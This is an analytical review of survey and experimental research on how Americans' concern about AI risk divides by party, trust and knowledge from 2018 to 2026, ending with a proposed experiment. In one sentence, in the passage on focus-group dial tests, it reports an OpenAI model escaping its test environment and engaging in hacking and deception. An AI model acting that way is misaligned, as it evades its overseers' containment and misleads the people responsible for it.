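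The theory of identity-protective cognition would explain this as loyalty, but people also choose employers they trust and leave those they don't. Company staff may also know more about their firm's precautions, and they have salaries to protect. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow people as they change jobs and see whether their beliefs change afterwards.

In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions about the future for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could reflect people wanting to keep agreeing with their group. It is also sensible for anyone who thinks their peers are well informed, because a change of mind among such people is evidence.

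One commenter thought bias explained the concerned group's position better than the sceptics', because the concerned group had more at stake personally. If AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters might also want to protect their identity as people who don't get carried away by dramatic stories. There isn't much evidence for either suggestion.

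If communities mainly defended their positions, new evidence should drive them apart. The forecasting panel asked some of the same people about AI's importance in the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, and the experts and superforecasters moved closer together:

| Expected importance of AI by 2040 (1 to 10) | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
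| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17, mostly because superforecasters raised their estimates. The gap between experts and the public grew slightly. Most participants (74%) stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more.

Rapid progress in AI is a likely reason for the rise. When the 2026 survey opened, the best AI model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

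## Party and concern about AI in the United States, 2018 to 2026

Party already divides Americans on climate and vaccines, so it is the obvious group allegiance to test among those who don't work on AI. Which party worries more about AI has changed since 2023, and the size of the gap depends heavily on what pollsters ask.

### How the parties changed places

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, compare the parties' answers, counting independents with the party they lean towards. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited:

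| | Republicans | Democrats | All US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 44% | 31% | 37% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 52% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |

The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate from the other two.

Between 2021 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, concern about AI rose by about 15 points in both parties. Over the next two years, it fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats, while the national figure changed by only 2. Republicans had been 13 points more concerned than Democrats, and that gap disappeared, mostly because Republicans became less concerned.

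McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, put the national figure for concern about AI at 52% in June 2026. They compare age groups rather than parties. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Young Americans lean more Democratic than older ones, so the changes by age and by party may partly be the same change.

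Republicans' greater concern in the early surveys does not fit Kahan's theory well, since many Republicans are hierarchical individualists, who under that theory should be less worried about new technology. The pattern also seems to be older than Pew's question. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, cite several earlier studies, including Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, in which conservatives tended to be more concerned about AI.

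Age explains little of the early gap. In 2023, people over 50 were about 14 points more likely to be concerned than younger people. If the share of people over 50 were 10 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, age would account for only 1.4 points of the 13-point gap.

### How much the gap depends on the question

In October 2025, four months after Pew found the parties level, Eom and colleagues also found little difference between them in their Wisconsin survey. About 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society. This agreement may not mean much, since few people would say that a powerful new technology carries almost no risk. But Republicans and Democrats were also about equally likely to choose one of the two strongest answers (47% and 49%).

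In a September 2026 poll for The Economist, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). That is a party gap of 24 points, compared with 2 in the Wisconsin survey.

The parties may have moved apart in the eleven months between the two surveys, but the surveys also differed in other ways. The Wisconsin team surveyed adults in general, while The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,401 registered voters, who probably follow politics more closely. In the published tables for that poll, questions about the direction of the country and Trump's job approval come first, followed soon after by confidence in his handling of AI. If people answered in that order, many would have had Trump in mind when they judged how serious the risks were.

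The effect of the question is easier to see when the same people answer several questions in the same week. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 US adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. But similar shares of both parties, and about 8 in 10 adults overall, wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

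Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) suggests why the parties differ more over the speed of AI development than over human control. Trump has resisted calls to slow development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, so saying that AI is developing too fast sounds like a criticism of him. Hardly any politician argues against human control. The agreement on human control may also be shallow, since respondents were not asked what they would give up for it.

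Party matters more when a question mentions the possible downsides of safety measures. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk if doing so might make it fall behind. Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to stay ahead of countries such as China.

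Someone can think extinction from AI is possible but very unlikely, or that it is more likely if China develops powerful AI first. Two voters with the same estimate of the danger could therefore want opposite policies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but that figure does not show what people want done about it.

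Republicans and Democrats disagree about the rivalry with China even when pollsters don't mention danger. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI. The gap between age groups was even larger, at 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30.

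The parties mostly agree when the choice is simply between safety and innovation. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters from September, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritized safety. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), more Republicans supported AI regulation than opposed it, even if it might let China take the lead, though Republicans were more opposed than Democrats were.

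### Party and AI use compared in one survey

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. Its results allow a direct comparison of the effects of party and AI use. Heavy users had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month, and non-users had not used it at all.

| | Government has done too little to regulate AI | AI's effect on the US will be negative |
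|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 80% | 41% |
| Republicans | 58% | 36% |
| Party gap | 22 points (±7) | 5 points (±7) |
| Non-users | 71% | 54% |
| Heavy users | 63% | 29% |
| Gap by use | 8 points (±9) | 25 points (±10) |

The margins of error are approximate, calculated from each group's size and the survey's weighting. Given these margins, views on regulation clearly differ by party and expectations about AI's effect clearly differ by AI use, but the smaller gap in each column could be due to chance. Neither large gap explains the other, because the parties use AI about equally (33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users).

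The comparison slightly overstates how much AI use matters relative to party, because it compares only the two extremes of use and leaves out the about 45% of people who used AI only occasionally, whereas the party comparison includes almost everyone.

The 25-point gap also doesn't show that learning about AI makes people more optimistic, because people who use AI more don't necessarily know more about it. Among the online workers that Tully and colleagues surveyed, those who knew more about AI used it less.

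The regulation question is also ambiguous because "the government" in 2026 meant Trump's. Democrats who said it had done too little might have wanted new rules, or might have been criticising the president. Republicans had no such partisan motive, yet 58% of them said the same.

Annenberg had asked the same questions in February and March, and 1,241 people answered both times:

| | Democrats, February–March | Democrats, June–July | Republicans, February–March | Republicans, June–July |
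|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% |

Republicans and Democrats moved in the same direction on all three questions, although the changes on the first two could be due to chance. The change on data centres was large, and slightly larger among Republicans. If Republicans had been defending a pro-AI position, their views should have changed less than Democrats' views did. But people can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without worrying about AI itself, so this is only weak evidence about how people view AI risk.

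Over the same four months, the gap between the shares of non-users and heavy users who expected a negative effect grew from 12 to 25 points. This increase could also be due to chance or to people changing groups. Heavy users fell from 38% to 34% of the sample, while non-users rose from 16% to 21%. If some pessimists stopped using AI, the gap would have widened without anyone changing their mind about its effects.

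The summer survey also asked about particular harms. The table shows the share of each party who expected AI to have a negative effect on each area over the next ten years:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 points |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 45% | 12 points |
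| Personal privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 points |

The gap between the parties was widest on the environment, which divided them long before AI did. Some Americans may be applying their existing political views to each new question about AI, without yet having a partisan view of AI as a whole.

### Jobs and beliefs about who gains

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to use AI often at work, but politics doesn't seem to be the reason. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) studied a Gallup panel of American workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans were frequent users in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for education, and it reversed when they also controlled for occupation and industry.

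An example with invented numbers shows how Democrats and Republicans can differ in their use of AI even if party has no effect on it. Suppose 40% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates often use AI at work, whatever their party. If half of Democrats have a degree, 30% of Democrats will be frequent users (half of 40% plus half of 20%). If a quarter of Republicans have a degree, 25% of Republicans will be frequent users. The five-point gap comes entirely from the difference in education.

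Bloom and Makridis found no reliable party difference through 2025 in whether workers thought AI might displace them. By early 2026 there was a gap of 4.2 percentage points, which education and occupation did not explain. Bloom and Makridis suggest that beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than people's circumstances. The gap is small and recent, however, and may not last.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a much larger difference in February and March, when 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. People may worry about something they don't expect to happen. The figures are also not adjusted for occupation, and a Democrat who writes reports in an office has more reason to worry than a Republican who repairs roofs.

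People's beliefs about who will gain from AI also seem to follow their politics. In "Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI", published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs. They used latent class analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers, and found four sets of beliefs (described in Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

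Some people expected AI to help workers and lower prices, while others expected companies to replace workers to save money. The optimists tended to support education and retraining, while those who felt threatened preferred policies to delay or prevent job losses. These beliefs aligned with existing political preferences. Borwein and colleagues warn that politicians could easily exploit the division. A single survey can't show whether people took these beliefs from their party or chose a party that shared their view of business.

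Rafe and colleagues applied the same method to Pew's survey of August 2024 and found that party mattered much less. They used 5,255 people's answers to nine questions. Six measured concern about particular harms, such as biased decisions, impersonation and job loss, but not loss of control or extinction. The other three covered general feelings about AI, trust in it and views on regulation. Four groups emerged:

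| | Share of US adults | Typical answer about the six harms |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, often little concern |

Roughly the same four groups appeared among Democrats and Republicans. Ten background characteristics, including party, ideology, age and education, together improved the model's fit by only 2.5%. Gender was the best predictor of being in the least concerned group.

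With other characteristics held constant, a Republican's odds of being in the most alarmed group instead of the largest one were 20% higher than a Democrat's. This is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about the direction of its five-step ideology scale. According to the results, each step towards the conservative end lowers those odds by 10%. A conservative Republican is two steps from a liberal Democrat, so their odds would be almost equal (1.20 × 0.90² = 0.97). But in the paper's list of variables, the scale runs the other way, which would make the conservative Republican's odds about 48% higher (1.20 ÷ 0.90²).

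The most alarmed people also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as worse problems in their communities than other respondents did. Rafe and colleagues interpret this as a sign of an underlying cultural worldview, but they did not measure worldviews. The same pattern would appear if the most alarmed people were generally anxious or tended to pick the strongest answer in any survey.

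The two studies can both be right if party affects what people want done about AI more than it affects how alarmed they are. That would fit the Annenberg survey, in which the party gap was 22 points on regulation and 5 points on AI's overall effect.

### Why the parties changed places

A change in knowledge is unlikely to have caused this shift. On Pew's question, Republicans went from 13 points more concerned than Democrats to 1 point less concerned in two years. That 14-point change is about 0.35 standard deviations if concern is roughly normally distributed. Tully and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on AI knowledge were about 0.11 standard deviations less afraid of AI. For knowledge to explain the shift, Republicans' AI knowledge would have had to rise by about three standard deviations relative to Democrats' (0.35 ÷ 0.11). Even if the link were three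 times as strong, it would have had to rise by a full standard deviation, the difference between an average student and one who outscores 84% of the class.

This calculation treats knowledge as one quantity. Republicans may have heard more about Chinese progress in AI and Democrats more about layoffs or electricity use, and a general quiz would not measure that difference. But party is a likely reason they would have heard different things.

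The change of president is a better explanation, at least for trust in government. Pew asked about confidence in AI's regulators and developers in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and again in February 2026, when Trump was. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report the shares with little or no confidence:

| | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
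|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans were 16 points more doubtful of the government than Democrats in 2024, and 13 points less doubtful in 2026. The parties had already switched positions by March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, when Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI. In the same survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do it, compared with a third of Republicans, so Democrats had not lost faith in regulation generally.

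People who stop trusting the regulator have good reason to worry more about what it regulates, so a loss of trust could have affected concern about AI without any group loyalty. But it can't explain most of the rise in Democrats' concern since 2021, because three quarters of that rise, from 31% to 46%, happened under Biden.

Trust in technology companies may also have played a part. Republicans and Democrats trusted these companies equally in 2024, but by 2026 distrust had fallen by 7 points among Republicans and risen by 6 among Democrats. Concern about AI changed by similar amounts between 2023 and 2025, falling by 9 points among Republicans and rising by 5 among Democrats. This similarity suggests a connection but doesn't show which came first. Democrats might distrust AI companies because they worry about AI, or because they see the companies as allies of Trump. Distrust also can't explain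 why Republicans used to worry more, since they were no more distrustful than Democrats in 2024.

If people were following cues from party leaders, the partisan gap should be widest on questions where those leaders have clearly taken sides. The AP-NORC results on pace and human control fit this well. The results on China fit less well, because the parties differ by 20 points on the importance of American leadership in AI even though, as Pew notes, Biden also emphasised keeping AI technology away from adversaries such as China.

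Republican leaders have also sent conflicting signals. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that the White House opposed an AI bill in Utah, and that the bill's sponsor, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia, publicly objected to the interference. Neither party's voters seem to have a settled position on who should regulate AI. In Politico's poll, Trump's voters were more likely than Kamala Harris's to want the federal government to do it (59% against 51%), but in Annenberg's survey from February and March, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want this (57% against 47%).

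Many Republicans also don't follow Trump on AI, or don't know where he stands. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. When asked what he prioritized, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were unsure.

Neither party has won over the public on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican advantage in a July New York Times/Siena poll.

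A question that names political leaders can still divide people sharply by party, even when they have no settled view of the policy. Annenberg asked whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, which Annenberg sees as a sign that AI is less polarised than other issues.

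Signals from people other than party leaders could also matter. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, attributes the Politico result on human extinction to warnings from AI industry leaders. That might help explain why this fear is so widespread, since those warnings don't come from either party. But the poll didn't test where people got the idea, and people can see a real possibility of disaster without being terrified.

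Most plausibly, the change of president made Democrats trust the government less on AI, views of the companies shifted with it, and Trump's position widened the gap between the parties on how fast AI should develop. These surveys can't separate the three causes, because all three changed at about the same time. If concern about AI switches sides again when the White House next changes party, while the companies and their products stay much the same, the presidency probably matters most.

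### What would show that identity-protective cognition has begun

A wide party gap in concern about AI would not be enough to show that Kahan's theory applies, since differences in trust and news sources could explain much of the gap, as they could with vaccines. Researchers could test the theory's more specific predictions on AI.

One prediction is that the gap between the parties should be widest among people who know the most about AI (b3 in the equation from the first section). To test this, pollsters would have to quiz people about AI and compare the parties at each level of knowledge, but none of the surveys above reports this comparison. They would also need to ask respondents where party leaders stand on AI. If the gap grows only among people who know their leaders' positions, those people may be following their leaders' cues. If it also grows with technical knowledge among people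 who know those positions equally well, that would fit Kahan's theory better.

Researchers would then have to check whether Democrats and Republicans who start with the same beliefs about a particular harm, such as loss of control, give less weight to a report when it embarrasses their own party.

The theory also requires that people suffer socially for disagreeing with their group. Pollsters could ask people what their friends think about AI and whether they would hesitate to contradict them. In September 2026 it would have been hard for Republicans to punish one another for disloyalty on AI policy, because so many of them were unsure what to think of Trump's policy.

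Opinions that people hold as part of an identity should also be fairly stable. Annenberg found a correlation of 0.64 between people's expectations of AI's effect on the country in the spring and in the summer. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some of the change between the two surveys comes from careless answers, so it is hard to judge how stable opinions are from this figure alone. A steady rise in the correlation over several years would suggest that opinions were becoming more stable.

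The clearest warning sign that concern about AI depends on party allegiance would be an event that moved the parties in opposite directions. If an AI system caused a serious accident and concern rose among Democrats but fell among Republicans, differences in what people already knew about AI would not explain the split well. Between the spring and summer of 2026, concern was still moving in the same direction in both parties.

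## Experiments that inform people about AI risk, 2023 to 2026

An experiment can show whether learning about AI risk makes people worry, which surveys can't do. If researchers randomly choose who reads a warning about AI, the readers and non-readers will on average have the same politics, schooling and earlier opinions. Any later difference in their concern that is too big to be chance must then come from the warning.

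Researchers can also compare the effect between groups. If a warning raises worry equally among Democrats and Republicans who know equally little, that supports the deficit model. If it raises worry in only one party, allegiance may be the reason, although earlier beliefs or distrust of the source could have the same effect.

### Warnings about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

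Participants saw five news headlines about catastrophic risks, five about present harms, five about AI's benefits, or none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that style would not differ between groups. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings, compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

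| | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, points out that extinction stories could still distract funders and regulators, an effect that an experiment on individuals can't show.

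The effect on existential risk was real but small. The increase of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale, and the increase of 0.31 is about 3% of the range of the ten-point scale. The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and a person can think AI capable of catastrophe without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology, but their article does not compare the left with the right or say whether the effect lasted.

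A full article may change people's views more than headlines do. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. ("X-risk" means existential risk.) Participants read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one about efforts to prevent it, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised the share who called the existential risk extremely high from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who called it extremely low to a third of the control group's.

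All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, by amounts too similar to tell apart. People who read the hopeful article were less frightened, but they found it more credible and were more likely to think regulation would work. Roniger asks for caution because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. In a reply to a reader, Roniger added that Republicans saw more risk than others but supported regulation less, similar to polls at the time.

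### Persuasive and popular are different things

An informal poll by the research group AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, found a much weaker effect. About 500 Americans in the main round estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated it again. Their first estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. After reading, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The real arguments raised estimates by an average of about 1.3 percentage points.

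Some people read a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three worst at raising estimates but among the three people found most compelling. They may have thought it was a good argument about music. In a first round with about 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that one-sided warnings may leave people with higher estimates than a debate would.

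The dummy argument is a reason to be careful with studies that ask people which message they like. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had 1,063 Americans repeatedly choose the most and least compelling of four messages drawn from a set of 18. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. But a message that ranks last can still raise concern, as the catastrophe headlines did.

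People can also become more worried without learning more. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, an honours project led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read a short story about a harm such as a deepfake or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Concern rose more when the story described one victim than when it gave statistics on the problem's scale. One victim's story doesn't show how common a harm is, so the extra concern came from vividness. This fits the part of the deficit model in which gripping stories outweigh better evidence.

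### Party, prior knowledge and the passage of time

The largest test of whether a message's effect depends on readers' politics or knowledge was about jobs rather than loss of control over AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician who warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none.

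Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These effects did not differ reliably by political ideology, knowledge of AI or country.

The statements also tended to move people away from their earlier opinions. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement increased mentions of job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic. People defending their existing views would have shown the opposite pattern, although those who already agreed with a statement also had less room to move toward it.

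The finding on ideology is less certain than one would expect from the sample size. If half the participants leaned left and half leaned right, the difference in the pessimistic statement's effect on the two sides would have a margin of error of about five points. That is nearly as large as the effect itself, so the statement could have had a considerably larger effect on one side. Battiston and colleagues also scored people on the worldview scales that Kahan uses, but they report group differences by ideology and not by worldview.

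About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered again, and the statements no longer made any detectable difference to their policy views. With roughly 750 people per group, the follow-up would probably have detected the 6.7-point effect if it had lasted in full, but could easily have missed an effect half that size. One short text probably has little influence compared with two months of news, which in this case included a US presidential election and the collapse of the German government.

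Greater concern about AI does not always change which policies people support. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who told some of 2,440 US adults that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and told the rest nothing. Taken together, the forecasts raised concern about unemployment, but nearer dates generally did not raise it further, and views on policies such as job retraining and a universal basic income did not change. The politician's statement in Battiston's study may have had more effect on policy views because it included a promise to act.

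Another experiment had people use AI rather than read about it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age adults in the UK use generative AI. Using it made them more favourable to the technology and did not make them feel more at risk. This fits the developers' prediction that familiarity calms people. However, the result covers only brief use of the tools available by mid-2024 and does not concern extinction.

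### The Harvard book talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a much-discussed 2026 study without random assignment, reports on a talk at Harvard in March by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study.

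About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. Roughly half worked outside academia, and only four were undergraduates. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The estimate rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and did not change for 54.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
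|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who already knew the arguments well changed their views least, which looks like good evidence that knowledge of the arguments matters. But they were no more worried than the newcomers at the start, as they should have been if hearing the arguments raises concern permanently. Either the effect wears off, or the newcomers who chose to come were already unusually worried.

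The audience was unusual in that 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who answered the same question in 2024. People who choose to attend a talk warning about AI may be readier than others to accept its message.

Without a control group, the study also can't separate the effect of the arguments from participants' wish to give the answer the speaker hoped for. The form divided estimates into seven ranges, so someone who moved from the 40–60% box to the next one counted as 20 points more worried. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unpersuaded, the results overstate the change. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, and could have avoided several by asking the same questions at a talk on another subject. They did not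 report participants' party, so the study can't test the effect of allegiance.

### Explanation, expert worry and the speaker's side

A warning about AI can explain how harm could happen, report that experts are worried, and reveal which side sees AI as a risk. Most of the messages above did at least two of these, so we can't tell which one produced their effects.

An experiment on climate change shows how to test an explanation separately from an appeal to authority. In Kim's *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust* (2025), which had 1,435 participants, some people read an article about the effects of climate change on Miami that explained how scientists had reached their conclusions, and others read one that relied mainly on the experts' authority. People accepted the explanation more readily, mainly because they felt less pressure to agree, but it did not increase their support for climate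 policy any more than the appeal to authority did.

Telling people what experts think about AI risk can reassure them. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates of extinction risk. A reader noticed that the text implied experts put the risk at around 5%, well below most participants' estimates. A participant who had said 24% would have had good reason to lower that estimate. The climate message in the 27-country test could cite near-unanimous agreement among experts, but a message about extinction from AI can't.

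ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which respondents trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general. Expert agreement about AI can still persuade people when the message is positive. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which messages about consensus changed how much people thought experts agreed, which in turn increased their support for AI research.

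Conservatives and liberals may react differently to the same authorities. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the consultancy held in July and August, in which people rated a script as they listened. Warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and engaged in hacking and deception, and reported a sizeable effect. The August script had been rewritten, however, so the incident may not account for the whole effect. The tests were meant to find a persuasive script and did not measure lasting change.

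DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested more rigorously whether a speaker's perceived political side affects persuasion, though not on AI risk. In their experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief of their own about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive, so most of its effect remained. Even that reduction may not reflect group loyalty, since it is reasonable to trust a biased source less.

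### An experiment that prompts identity

Siyu Wang of Villanova University has designed an experiment that varies identity instead of information. In the registered design (Wang 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*), 600 to 800 participants first say what consequences they expect from AI. A random third then reflect on belonging to an economic group, a third on belonging to a cultural group, and a third on neither. Everyone then answers policy questions and divides $100 between four organisations that deal with different economic and social problems.

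The registration was last updated in September 2026, when the study was still in development, and Wang has not posted results there. Participants state their expectations before they reflect on identity, so the experiment can show whether identity changes what people want done about AI, but not whether it changes how dangerous they think AI is. Kahan's theory is mostly about the second question. Donations might also change for reasons other than group allegiance, since thinking about factory work may remind participants that retraining matters.

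Even with 800 people, the experiment could miss a moderate difference between identity groups. It has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about half a standard deviation. When the parties switched places on concern about AI between 2023 and 2025, the shift was smaller, at about 0.35 standard deviations.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies both the argument about AI risk and the political party of the person making it. An experiment that varied both could distinguish between the main explanations, at least for one specific harm such as loss of control.

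Researchers would first ask people how likely they think that harm is, quiz them on AI, and ask where they think each party's leaders stand. They would then randomly give each person one of three messages: an explanation of how people could lose control of AI, a report that many experts are worried about it, or a statement saying only that the speaker is worried. The speaker would be an invented politician from the reader's own party, one from the other party, or someone with no stated party. There would be nine versions in all, and a separate group would read nothing. Everyone would rate the risk again immediately afterwards and two months later.

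The explanations predict different results:

| | Explanation from the other party's politician | Expert worry reported by the other party's politician | Bare statement from own party's politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit model | Concern rises as much as with any other speaker | Concern rises as much as with any other speaker | Little change |
| Identity-protective cognition | Little change or a fall, especially among people who know most | Little change or a fall, especially among people who know most | Concern rises |
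| Elite cues | Little change or a fall | Little change or a fall | Concern rises about as much as with a full explanation |
| Distrust of the source | Concern rises, because readers can judge the argument themselves | Little change | Concern rises a little |

The difference between the first two columns is the most useful for telling loyalty from distrust. A reader who distrusts a politician has good reason to doubt the politician's claim that experts are worried, but can check an explanation without trusting anyone. If people dismiss the claim and the explanation equally, and they started with the same beliefs as the people who accept them, loyalty is the more likely reason.

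Running the same experiment on climate change would make the results easier to interpret. If the speaker's party made no difference in the AI experiment, Kahan's theory might be wrong, or AI might not yet be a sign of group membership, and the climate results would help to tell which. Researchers should also ask participants what they expected the speaker to say, since an unexpected warning is more informative, as in the HPV experiment with the invented professors.

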